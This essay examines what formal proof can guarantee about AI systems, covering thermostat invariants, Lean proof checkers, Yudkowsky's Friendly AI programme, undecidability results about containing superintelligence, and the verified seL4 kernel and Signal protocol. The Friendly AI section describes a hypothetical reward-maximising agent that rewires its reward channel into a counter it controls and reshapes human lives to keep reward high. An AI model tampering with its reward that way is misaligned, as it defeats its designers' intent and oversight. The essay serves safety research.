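# What can be proven about an AI mind, and how its design decides

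## What a proof about a mind would be a proof of

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. Engineers apply it to flight controls, pacemakers, compilers and operating system kernels, where a rare fault can kill someone or cost a fortune. Since at least 2005, a small number of AI researchers have asked whether it could also work for a machine that reasons in general, so that its builders could prove, before switching it on, that it will keep pursuing the goals they intended. The answer depends largely on the machine's architecture, meaning its parts, what each of them computes and how they pass information.

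### A heater and its proof

In a simple thermostat, a program reads a thermometer once a minute. It switches a heater on if the reading is 24 degrees or less, and off otherwise. The owner does not want the room to overheat, so the temperature must be at most 25 degrees at every reading. That requirement is the specification, the precise statement of what the system must do or never do.

Running the program for a week would test it only on that week's weather, whereas a proof would cover every week. The proof can't rest on the program's text alone, because the text contains nothing about rooms. It also needs a world model, a mathematical description of the surroundings in which the system acts. Suppose that the room warms by at most one degree a minute with the heater on and does not warm at all with the heater off, that the thermometer is accurate, and that the room starts at 25 degrees or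 below. Let T be the temperature at one reading and T′ the temperature at the next. If T ≤ 24, the heater goes on, and T′ ≤ T + 1 ≤ 25. If 24 < T ≤ 25, the heater goes off, and T′ ≤ T ≤ 25. A room within the limit at one reading is therefore within it at the next, and because the room starts within the limit, it is within it at every reading. Being within the limit is an invariant, the mathematical term for a property that every step of a process preserves.

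On a sunny afternoon the room may reach 28 degrees with the heater off. The proof is still valid, but one of its premises about warming was false. These premises belong to the trusted base, which is everything that the proof does not check but that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. The trusted base also includes the thermometer, the switch, the processor, the compiler that turned the program into machine code, and the specification. A program that never switches the heater on would satisfy this specification but let the owner's pipes freeze.

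We can also prove, without the world model, a weaker theorem that the program sends the signal "off" whenever the reading is above 24. This holds in both sun and shade. But it covers only what the program does, and the owner cares about what happens in the room.

Theorems about real software have the same form. Leonardo de Moura, chief architect of the programming and proof language Lean, presented one about zlib, a file compression library, in his talk *Lean* (2026). A general-purpose AI had translated zlib into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, at every compression level, for any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte). The theorem does not require the compressed file to be smaller than the original, so a "compressor" that left every file at full length could also satisfy it.

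### Why a long proof can be as safe as a short one

A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of logic. In Lean, this program is called the kernel. A much larger layer of software helps people and machines write proofs, but nobody has to trust that layer, because the kernel should reject any faulty proof that results from a mistake there. Nobody has to trust the proof's author either. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) let AI systems write the correctness proofs for cryptographic code already in production use, because the kernel checks everything the AI writes.

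Human readers check long proofs less reliably, because they can miss an error at any step. Suppose each step has a one in 10,000 chance of hiding an error that the reader overlooks. A proof of ten steps then has a 99.9% chance of being sound, and a proof of 10,000 steps has about a 37% chance. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on it and ended up "99% sure", as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta* recounts. Hales then worked until 2014 to have a machine check it.

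Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a September 2005 mailing-list message, which Luke Muehlhauser quotes in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, he argued that if the logical system is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because there are "no independent sources of failure". The axioms might contradict one another, or the checker might have a bug, but all the steps share those risks, so a longer proof does not add new ones.

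A proof far longer than the remark's ten thousand steps appeared on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released one of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, open since 1859, concerns a function whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that every zero lies on a single line in the complex plane, apart from a well-understood family at the negative even numbers. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for any human to check, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

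A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Number theorists had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers by different programmers accepted the result. Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records 175,187 files, no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and a running time of under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads for nanoda, a checker independent of Lean's own. For comparison, Muehlhauser's post mentions a 2007 digital signature scheme whose "provable security" depended on a four-page proof. The proof contained an error nobody had noticed, and other cryptographers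 broke the scheme two years later.

Checkers do fail. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to a missing check on one kind of definition, which let a short proof establish a contradiction, and hence anything at all. A week-old version of nanoda also accepted the file, because of an unrelated bug. The danger therefore comes from an author, human or machine, who finds the one weak spot, and does not grow with the length of the proof. Lean's developers issued a fix within an hour of the report. A more thorough remedy is con-leche, a checker that Joachim Breitner (2026) describes in *Riemann con leche*. It comes with a proof, relative to set theory, that it never accepts a false theorem, and it was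 among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. Such work makes the trusted base smaller and easier to inspect, but some of it always remains, because even a verified checker has to run on something. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (2015) describes an earlier prover that runs on 8,200 lines of verified machine code, which still needs an unverified 200-line program to start it.

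The statement of the theorem is more open to error than the proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem looks right and compiles, but it is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove it would discover the mistake, but trying to prove a true statement would not reveal that it differs from the intended one. Longer statements are also harder to check. Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis in a couple of lines, while the statement of a recent machine-checked result, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions that matter.

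### Friendliness as an invariant

Nobody has a two-line definition of a machine that is good for people. Yudkowsky (2005) tried to say what form one should take in *Technical definitions of FAI*, a mailing-list post of 21 January 2005. FAI stands for "Friendly AI", his name for an AI whose goals are in fact good for humanity. He had in mind a recursively self-improving optimizer, a program that searches for actions that achieve its goal and also rewrites itself to search better. He defined Friendliness technically as an invariant that one can prove such a program obeys. The heater's invariant only had to hold as time passed, but this one has to hold through every change to the program it describes, which raises logical difficulties of its own.

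The proof he wanted would hold given the starting code, the starting data and chips that behave as their designer specified. He wanted to handle hardware faults by estimating their rate and requiring that no single flipped bit could wreck the system.

He was equally clear that a theorem of this kind could be true and still help nobody. His example was a buildable version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealisation of an agent that chooses whatever actions will bring it the most reward. Suppose its designers prove that it will always maximise its "reward channel", meaning a big green button that they press when they are pleased. The AI might alter the channel so that it becomes a counter in the AI's own memory, which the AI can increase at will. The counter still fits the formal definition, so the theorem still holds. Even if the channel stays where the designers put it, the AI would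 reshape everything within its reach, including human lives, to keep the reward high.

From this he derived four problems:

1. Specify a class of invariants such that one can prove a self-improving optimizer stays within them.
2. Given one of those invariants, design an optimizer that proves itself to follow it. The proof may be conditional, for instance on the consistency of ordinary arithmetic.
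3. Find a framework, with a verification procedure, for translating a human intention into an invariant.
4. Intend something good.

Only the first two are verification in the sense that applies to heaters and compression libraries. For the third, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to examine the whole causal process that produced it, including its programmers, and report anything a human would call a mistake. He would have accepted about 90% confidence there, compared with the near-certainty he expected for the transistors. So even in this ambitious programme, the step from what people want to what the theorem states would have been less certain than the theorem itself.

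### The search and its consequences

Yudkowsky proposed to prove something about the search by which an AI finds its actions, not about what a superintelligent machine will do to the world over a century, which nobody can prove much about. The theorem would be roughly that if the chip's transistors work as they should, the AI running on it will always *try* to be Friendly. Even with such a proof, cosmic rays could overwrite the program, and the builders could be wrong about what is in front of them. Muehlhauser also read him as seeking proofs about an AI's internal structure that would raise confidence in it, rather than proofs about its behaviour in the physical world.

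This corresponds to the heater's weaker theorem, about sending the signal "off", but the weaker theorem is much harder to state for a mind. "Try to be Friendly" needs an exact definition, which has to include how the AI learns a model of reality from experience and how it identifies the things in that model that its goals concern. The heater's designer could write down the world model as a premise, but the AI builds its own, so that model becomes part of what must be proven about the AI. In the green button example, the AI's search does exactly what the theorem requires, and the failure lies in what "reward channel" has come to refer to. Proving things about the search avoids the need to predict the future, but it still requires saying what the agent's concepts must correspond to, which is no easier than in the direct approach.

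Some proposals aim to prove claims about consequences. *Provably safe systems* (2023) describes DNA synthesis machines that will not run without a proof of safety, and biochemical design software that produces only designs that are provably safe for humans. Proving that something is safe for humans requires a world model that includes human biology, and no existing model of human biology is exact enough for such a proof.

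Sceptics objected on more practical grounds that no machine-intelligence project had ever worked by proof, that the products were mostly helpful anyway, and that extensive testing suits most programs better. The point about testing is fair for most programs. But tests support a conclusion about untried cases only as far as those cases resemble the tried ones, and a machine more capable than its testers will eventually meet situations they could not have staged.

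### Which designs are open to proof

*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, which Muehlhauser wrote for MIRI in August 2013, describes what he took to be a common view among specialists. Testing from outside gives some confidence in any system, but a system that people can inspect also allows other methods, including proof. In a logic-based AI, the knowledge and the rules of inference are explicit statements with exact meanings, so a verifier can reason about them. A neural network stores what it has learned in a mass of numerical weights, and an engineer who reads them learns little about why it gave a particular answer. Unfortunately, the opaque methods were also among the most powerful. The gap has widened since, and the strongest AI systems of 2026 are neural networks.

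Muehlhauser acknowledges that formal methods have limits even for explicit designs. He cites a 1993 paper by John Fox, who observed that a guarantee is only as good as the specifier's ability to foresee hazards, and that every real system operates in surroundings nobody can monitor completely. The formal work on CICS, a software project often cited as a major success for formal methods, covered about a tenth of the system.

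Muehlhauser ended with three doubts about the common view. A logical system with 200 rules may be easier to understand than a probabilistic network with 200 nodes, but it is unclear whether that holds at 100,000 of each. The distinction may also matter less than it seems, since either kind of system can express the same probabilistic model of the world. And some of the apparent transparency may come from the tools people use to inspect a system.

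The Riemann proof supports the doubt about scale, because no human can take it in even though it consists entirely of explicit logical statements. Machines verified it in minutes without anybody understanding it, which shows that verification and understanding are separate, although the common view treats them as one. A proof needs an object with an exact mathematical meaning, and a neural network has one because it is a long sequence of additions, multiplications and other simple operations. The difficulty is that a specification about pedestrians has to refer to pedestrians, and there may be nothing in a list of weights that plainly stands for one. Size is a further obstacle, and so is Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s that rules out any general method for deciding what arbitrary programs do.

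Two months later, in the post that quotes the remark about ten thousand steps, Muehlhauser warned against the phrase "provably friendly", because nobody can be completely certain that a formal specification captures everything people care about or that a complex proof is free of error. He added that friendliness is probably much harder to specify than security, because it involves a lot of philosophy, which humans are notoriously bad at. MIRI's message, he wrote, was that an AI proved correct might work and an AI without such a proof definitely won't. He argued at length for the first claim but only asserted the second, which is the one that would justify the whole enterprise. He allowed that the proofs might cover only the top layer of an agent.

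In a later reply to a reader's question, MIRI moved further from verification. It explained that its researchers did not generally think in terms of proving an AI friendly. They used proofs mainly to expose flaws in proposals, and for a real system they expected at most statistical guarantees, such as an error rate that vanishes under stated assumptions. The main difficulty was in design, where they had to work out which properties an aligned system should have and what assumptions about the world those properties rely on. This problem, now treated as the main one, is close to the third of Yudkowsky's four.

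Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, gives proof a larger role. She thinks people will probably design architectures that make proving easier, rather than try to prove things about architectures optimised for capability alone. She also thinks that some properties do not depend on the details of a design, so a single theorem could cover a whole class of systems, including the most capable ones. And a system might produce some of the proofs itself while it runs, with a rigorous part that lets the untrustworthy part act only on proposals the rigorous part has proved safe. In her scheme, formal verification comes after theory, experiment and an engineering stage that tracks where the models depart from reality. Competition is the weak point, because if the provable design is much less capable than the opaque one, somebody will build the opaque one.

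In 2005 Yudkowsky expected that proofs about a self-improving AI would be manageable only if the AI could reason deductively at least as well as a human mathematician. The Riemann proof shows that this is now possible. Finding proofs is becoming easy, but we still have to decide what to prove and what the proof should be about.

Muehlhauser's October post opens with a case from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could decrypt messages in his encryption system only by factoring a very large number. His theorem suggests three questions to ask about any proof about an artificial mind: which property did someone prove, of what object, and on what assumptions? The property Rabin proved did not cover an attacker who tricks the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing, and Ron Rivest soon pointed out that this attacker has a much easier job. The object was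 a mathematical function, but a computer that runs such a function draws power and gives off radiation, and attackers have broken encryption by measuring them. The assumption was that factoring large numbers is hard, which nobody has proved.

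## Theorems that say a general mind cannot be verified

Rabin's theorem concerned one encryption system, but the best-known arguments against verifying AI rest on theorems about all programs. They descend from the halting problem, which Alan Turing settled in 1936. The problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. Running the program gives an answer only if it stops, because a program that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow.

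Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose that a program H could. Then someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when its input is its own text. If H answers "stops", D loops forever, and if H answers "runs forever", D stops. When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H answers, so H is wrong about this run. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H cannot exist. A class of questions is decidable if some procedure always answers them correctly in finite time, so the halting problem is undecidable.

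### An agent that waits for another program

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a result about dangerous machines. It describes an agent that simulates some program M in isolation and, if the simulation ever ends, does something that harms people. The simulation itself hurts nobody, so the agent is dangerous if M stops and harmless if M runs forever. Suppose there were a perfect safety checker, a program that could read any agent's code and correctly decide whether the agent is dangerous. To find out whether M stops, we could build the agent around M and give its code to the checker without running it. The checker would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no perfect safety checker can exist.

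The same argument works for almost any property of what a program computes, meaning which output it gives for which input. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide which programs have it. To prove this, suppose that a program that never outputs anything lacks the property (if it has the property, use the opposite property instead), and let q be a program that has it. Given M and an input, write a new program that first simulates M on that input and then behaves exactly like q. If M stops, the new program computes what q computes, so it has the property. If M never stops, the new program never outputs anything, so it lacks the property. Anyone who could decide the property could therefore decide whether M stops.

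Rice's theorem does not cover how a program is built or how fast it runs. A procedure can decide whether a program has fewer than a thousand lines. It can also decide whether an agent always replies within a million steps with something from an approved list. The agent can read at most a million symbols in that many steps, so there are only finitely many cases to try.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, uses this distinction against Alfonseca and colleagues, who had inferred from Rice's theorem that we might not even know when a superintelligent machine had arrived. Fox replies that intelligence depends partly on speed. A chatbot that took a year over each reply would seem less intelligent than one that gave the same replies at once. Intelligence therefore depends on more than inputs and outputs, so the theorem does not apply to it. Whether intelligence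 is decidable remains open. Fox's analysis also matters for design, because a trait that some procedure can check in every machine has to be defined partly by how the machine works.

Alfonseca and colleagues knew that engineers verify restricted kinds of program, such as those used in train scheduling. They thought this did not help with superintelligence, which they believed must be able to simulate any program. But that ability does not make an agent's safety hard to establish. An agent that simulates any program it receives and then prints "done" is plainly harmless. Roman Yampolskiy, who is pessimistic about controlling AI, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result "only for arbitrary programs".

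### A trilemma for verifiers

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) gives a much more elaborate argument that no verifier for general AI can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound verifier never approves a system that breaks the specification, and a complete one approves every system that meets it. A tractable verifier's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

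If the system can receive unlimited inputs, Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is sound and complete and always finishes. Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 shows that proof from fixed axioms is also limited, because any consistent set of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic, and whose proofs a machine can recognise, leaves some true statements unproven. For some of the agents that wait for M, "this agent is harmless" is such a statement. If every harmless one had a proof that it was harmless, a machine could settle the halting problem by running M while searching for the proof, since eventually either M would halt or the search would succeed.

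Real computers are finite, and an exhaustive search can answer every question about one finite machine in one finite environment. Gumbau Mezquita replies that the worst cases are PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and any amount of time. Most computer scientists believe that no tractable method exists for such problems. To cover all finite machines together, he invokes Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. The proof lays out a computation as a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. A finite grid can hold the whole computation only if the computation stops.

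The trilemma is correct for verifiers that must handle every system and every specification. Gumbau Mezquita draws the stronger conclusion that a guarantee for a bounded domain does not generalise and that guarantees for an unbounded domain are impossible. The thermostat is a counterexample, because its short proof holds for an unlimited number of readings. He also shows that any verifier that observes only finitely many of a system's responses will miss some system that behaves well in those responses and badly in others. This is true of testing, but he extends it to every verifier that finishes in finite time, even though a verifier can read the program instead of sampling its responses.

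He then lets the system rewrite itself according to a rule that turns each program into a successor. He considers the set of programs whose safety status stays the same after the rewrite, which contains safe programs with safe successors and unsafe programs with unsafe successors. Using Rice's theorem again, he proves that for certain rules no algorithm can decide which programs belong to this set. He concludes that no algorithm can determine whether a program known to be safe will have a safe successor. Lasting safety certificates would then be possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute, which he classes as narrow AI.

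The conclusion does not follow, and his own example shows why. In it, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input. The rewriting rule produces programs that give no output for any input except possibly 0, so no successor is safe. Anyone who knows that a program is safe therefore knows that its safety will not last. The set is undecidable only because it is hard to tell which programs were safe to begin with.

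A different rule does give the result he wants. Let the present agent do nothing except display the text of some program M, and let its successor be an agent that waits for M to halt and then does harm. The present agent is harmless, but no procedure can decide for every M whether the successor is harmless too. So no general checker can handle unrestricted rewriting, but verification may still be possible when rewriting is restricted. For example, a chess program might keep rewriting the part that ranks moves but never the part that discards illegal ones. Its play could change indefinitely, and a short proof would still show that it never makes an illegal move. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not hold if the designers allow only a small, fixed set of rewrites, which would limit self-improvement somewhat. Another restriction is to require a proof before each rewrite, which raises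 the question of whether an agent can trust its own proofs.

He also does not think that a second AI could supervise the first, because an adequate supervisor would need to be just as general and would need its own supervisor. He overlooks how simple a proof checker can be. The program nanoda confirmed 17 million lines of proof about the Riemann hypothesis, none of which it could have found. If the supervised AI has to supply the proof, its supervisor can be small and fixed.

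### Designs that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept Rice's theorem in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, but point out that nobody has to deploy an arbitrary program. They propose starting with a finite set of components that provably meet the specification and combining them only by operations that provably preserve it. This produces an infinite family of systems, each of which provably meets the specification because of how it was built.

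They also want every system to halt. An ordinary neural network does, because it performs a fixed number of arithmetic steps for each input. If the input has L bits, a verifier can try all 2^L inputs and pass each output to a "judge", a program that decides whether the output is acceptable. This gives a certain answer but is impractical, because an input of 300 bits, enough for a few words of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. An agent that calls a language model in a loop might never stop, so they would add a counter that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps.

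Guaranteed halting is not enough to make other properties decidable, although Melo and colleagues write that it is. For example, an agent could receive a number n, simulate a program M for n steps, and misbehave if M has stopped by then. This agent halts on every input, but it is safe on all of them only if M never stops, so no procedure can decide the safety of all such agents. The networks that Melo and colleagues describe can be checked because they both halt and have inputs of a fixed length.

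Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking finite machines one at a time doesn't help when an AI might turn itself into any of them, and that Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a general method for checking them all. But if every permitted operation preserves the property, every system in the family has it, so no search is needed. A more serious worry is that the family may contain no very capable systems. The paper's simple worked example is an image classifier that reports its confidence that a picture shows a cat, with an extra function to keep the number between 0 and 1.

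### Power that nobody can prove

A buyer may want proof that a system is powerful as well as safe. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, found a limit to such proofs in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He studied predictors, which are programs that predict each bit of a sequence from the bits before it. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is n-strong if it learns every sequence whose complexity is at most n.

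Legg proved that an n-strong predictor must itself have a complexity of roughly n or more. For any predictor p, one can write a program that runs p at each step and outputs the opposite of the bit p predicts, so p gets every bit wrong. The program is only slightly longer than p, so the sequence it outputs is barely more complex than p. If p is n-strong, that sequence must have a complexity above n, so p's own complexity can't be much below n.

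For large enough n, no proof from a given consistent set of axioms can show that a particular predictor is n-strong. Suppose a program searched through all proofs from those axioms until it found one showing that some particular predictor is n-strong, and then output that predictor. The program would need the axioms, a search routine and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down, so for large n it would be far shorter than n bits. If the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of an n-strong predictor, but no n-strong predictor has a short description. The search therefore cannot succeed, even though Legg also showed that n-strong predictors exist. He put the threshold at around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and computer, and concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

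The difficulty comes entirely from sequences that are practically impossible to compute. Legg also proved that one short predictor learns every sequence that some program can generate in fewer than 2^n steps by the nth bit, and the same holds for faster-growing limits. The theorem also concerns a predictor's strength, which a safety proof doesn't have to establish. An engineer who cannot prove that a predictor is 2,000-strong may still be able to prove that the controller around it never opens a valve above a set pressure.

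*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to safety. Hasan encodes one interaction as a string containing the input, the system's output and the policy the output must obey. He shows that, for large n, no sound set of axioms can prove that even one such string both complies with the policy and has complexity greater than n. He infers that no verifier can certify all the compliant strings above a given complexity.

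However, only the claim about complexity is unprovable. Gregory Chaitin had shown in 1974 that no fixed set of axioms can prove that any particular string has high complexity. Compliance with a policy can still be easy to prove. If the policy is a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour and the string contains a log of speeds, reading the log shows whether the limit was obeyed, however irregular the numbers are. Legg's argument works because n-strong predictors have to be complex. Hasan's conclusion fails because a string can obey a speed limit without being complex.

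### Safe, trusted and general

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. They define a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

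In the simplest version, an AI called A always gives an answer when someone asks whether a program will stop. The proof uses a program G that asks A about G itself. G loops for ever if A answers that G stops, and stops at once if A answers anything else. If A is safe, it cannot answer that G stops or that G runs for ever, because either answer would be false. It has to answer "don't know", and G then stops. A human who assumes that A is safe can follow this reasoning and prove that G stops. The human can therefore solve a problem that A cannot, so A is not an AGI.

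The result depends mostly on the definitions. A human who trusts A can assume that A is safe. A cannot assume this about itself, because by Löb's theorem a consistent system of logic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. Without that assumption, the human has no proof either. A different AI that assumed A was safe would solve the problem immediately, and people have blind spots of the same kind, so the gap does not separate people from machines. For example, if a perfectly truthful woman is asked, "Will you answer no to this question?", both "yes" and "no" would be false, so she has to stay silent. A bystander who trusts her knows that the right answer is no.

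The definition of AGI is also strict, since a single missed problem disqualifies a system. An AI that cured every disease but answered "don't know" about G would not qualify. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns worst cases and that practical deployments can rely on looser notions of safety and trust. They also consider a slightly looser notion of safety, in which a system's stated probabilities need only be within 0.25 of the truth. Even then, if the system always finishes, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99% but on which the system must abstain.

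### From "not every system" to "no system"

A proof that no procedure can decide every system leaves open the possibility of certifying some systems. Mathematicians have proved, for example, that no procedure decides for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers, yet x + 2 = 5 is easy to solve. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites several of these theorems as evidence that alignment is unsolvable, but grants that they are worst-case results and do not make every restricted system hard to verify. He maintains that they count against a general procedure for certifying AI in open-ended use. This is true, but a developer who wants to release one system does not need a general procedure.

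The theorems apply to a verifier that must judge any program it is given. A designer can instead write the system and its proof together, and change the system wherever the proof fails. The theorems' proofs use an agent that waits for an unknown program to finish and then hurts people, which nobody trying to build a safe agent would design. The verifier can also reject every system that comes without a proof. It would then be sound but not complete, meaning that it would never accept an unsafe system but would reject some safe ones. Many compilers similarly reject a program that adds a number to a word, even if the faulty line could never run, and the programmer rewrites the line.

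For some specifications, this policy sacrifices less than one might expect. Suppose that a program can check each output against the specification before the output takes effect. Take an agent that is safe but has no proof of safety, and add a routine that replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless default. The new agent is provably safe, provided that the routine is correct. Because the original agent was already safe, the routine never replaces anything, and the new agent gives the same outputs slightly later. Melo and colleagues recommend a filter of this kind. It requires a specification that a program can check by looking at an output, and "harms nobody" is not one, because harm depends on the output's later effects in the world.

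Verification does limit generality to some extent. Suppose that a verifier approves only programs that always stop, and number the approved programs p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. Another program could take a number n, run pₙ on n and add one to the result. This program always stops, but it differs from every approved program on at least one input, so it does something that no approved program does. If the verifier's axioms are as strong as those of ordinary mathematics, the excluded tasks are unlikely to matter in practice. Adding a step counter to any program with a provable time limit makes it provably stop, so the verifier excludes only tasks that no program can do within such a limit.

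*A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope* (Floridi, 2025) proposes a much broader law. Floridi measures certainty as one minus the worst-case error rate, and scope as the Kolmogorov complexity of a system's inputs and outputs. He conjectures that their product never exceeds some constant, though he suspects this will turn out to be an empirical regularity, not a theorem. The formula captures the idea poorly. The set of all files under a gigabyte has a tiny complexity because one line describes it, while a particular collection of a million random files has an enormous one. A program that copies its input would handle that collection with perfect certainty and so violate the conjecture, unless the restriction to "sufficiently expressive" systems excludes it. The zlib theorem covers an immense variety of files, and it could be proven because "returns the original"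 is easy to state exactly. Such proofs need an exact specification, which wide-ranging tasks such as giving good advice rarely have.

Rejecting good designs may be a bigger problem in practice. A trained network can be safe even if nobody can prove it, and a strict verifier would reject it along with the dangerous ones. Similarly, Gumbau Mezquita notes that an AI that must attach a proof to each action could not take a safe action if the proof were longer than the checker allows.

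Computing time still limits verification on finite machines. For any time limit T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that does not stop within T steps. People who trust the AI can prove in a few lines that the program runs past T, but the AI has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps. In practice, a similar problem arises even in simple neural networks, where every known method of exact verification can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

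## Ordinary software: an operating-system kernel and Signal's encryption code

The impossibility theorems don't rule out a program that people design together with its proof. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. This kind of kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware directly, and is unrelated to Lean's proof-checking kernel. It determines which program runs next and which memory each program may read or change, so an error in it can expose everything else on the machine. A team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed the first proof of seL4 in 2009. Gerwin Klein and colleagues described the work that year in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*.

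### Code that does only what a simpler description allows

The specification of seL4 describes in a formal language what each kernel operation does, but leaves out most of how it does it. When the processor becomes free, for example, the specification allows the kernel to pick any program that is ready to run, or to idle. The real code, written in the programming language C, keeps waiting programs in queues by priority and takes the first one from the highest-priority queue. The specification therefore allows everything the code can do, along with some behaviours the code doesn't have. Computer scientists call this relation refinement.

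To prove it, the team first stated which contents of the computer's memory correspond to which abstract states. A chain of records linked by memory addresses, for instance, might correspond to a plain list of programs. The team then showed that whenever the code steps from a state s to a state s′, and s corresponds to an abstract state a, the description allows a step from a to some a′ that corresponds to s′. The code and the description start in corresponding states, so they stay in corresponding states however long the kernel runs. The reasoning has the same form as the heater's proof, but seL4 needed many invariants instead of one. For example, a step can go wrong if a chain of records loops back on itself, so the team had to prove that no kernel operation ever creates such a loop.

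Anything true of every behaviour of the description is also true of every behaviour of the code, so engineers can prove further properties of the kernel by reasoning about the short description instead of the C code. The refinement proof also shows directly that the kernel never crashes and never writes outside the memory it is supposed to write to.

Secrecy does not carry over in this way. Suppose the code chose between two waiting programs according to one bit of a password. The description allows either choice, so the code would still refine it, but anyone who saw which program ran would learn the bit. The leak shows up only when someone compares runs with different passwords. The seL4 team proved secrecy separately in 2013, using a description that left fewer choices open. That theorem does not cover what an attacker can learn by timing the machine.

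### What the kernel's designers gave up

The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof has about 200,000 lines in Isabelle, a proof assistant older than Lean. Klein and colleagues put the effort for the proof at about 20 person-years, roughly nine of which went into general tools and libraries. Designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. A person-year is one person's work for a year, and several people worked at once, so the project lasted about five years. Some journalists have confused person-years with calendar years. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, for example, gives the 20 person-years as twenty years.

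Testing and ordinary use had revealed 16 errors in the C code before the work of proving it correct was well under way. The proof work revealed another 144. Most were simple slips, such as typing errors or a change someone made in one place and forgot to make in another.

The team could finish the proof because it had designed the kernel with the proof in mind. The kernel runs on one processor, handles one event at a time, and accepts interruptions only at a few chosen points. If two sequences of ten steps could interleave freely, there would be 184,756 possible orders, and a proof would have to cover all of them. The programmers also avoided some ordinary features of C. They never stored a function's address to call it later, because a reader then couldn't tell from the code which function would run. They also never took the address of a local variable, so no other part of the program could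 change one unnoticed.

Most kernels allocate the memory they need themselves, using rules that can be intricate. The most important choice in seL4 was to leave allocation to ordinary programs outside the kernel and have the kernel check only that each request is legal. The allocation code can then be complicated or faulty without affecting the theorem.

These restrictions barely slowed seL4, which ran about as fast as comparable kernels, but they limited what it could include. The kernel contains no file system or network software, which have to run outside it as ordinary, unproven programs. Linux, which includes both, has tens of millions of lines of code. The 2009 theorem also assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, 600 lines of low-level assembly code and the hardware were correct. Later work checked the compiled machine code against the C code, so the compiler no longer had to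 be trusted.

### Signal's encryption, down to the machine code

Seventeen years later, AI agents can do much of this work. On 10 November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind had verified the core cryptographic protections in the messaging app Signal. WhatsApp and Google Messages also base their encryption on Signal's protocol. DeepMind completed the project in four weeks using AlphaProof Code, a system that coordinates several AI models to draft specifications, write proofs in Lean and audit the results.

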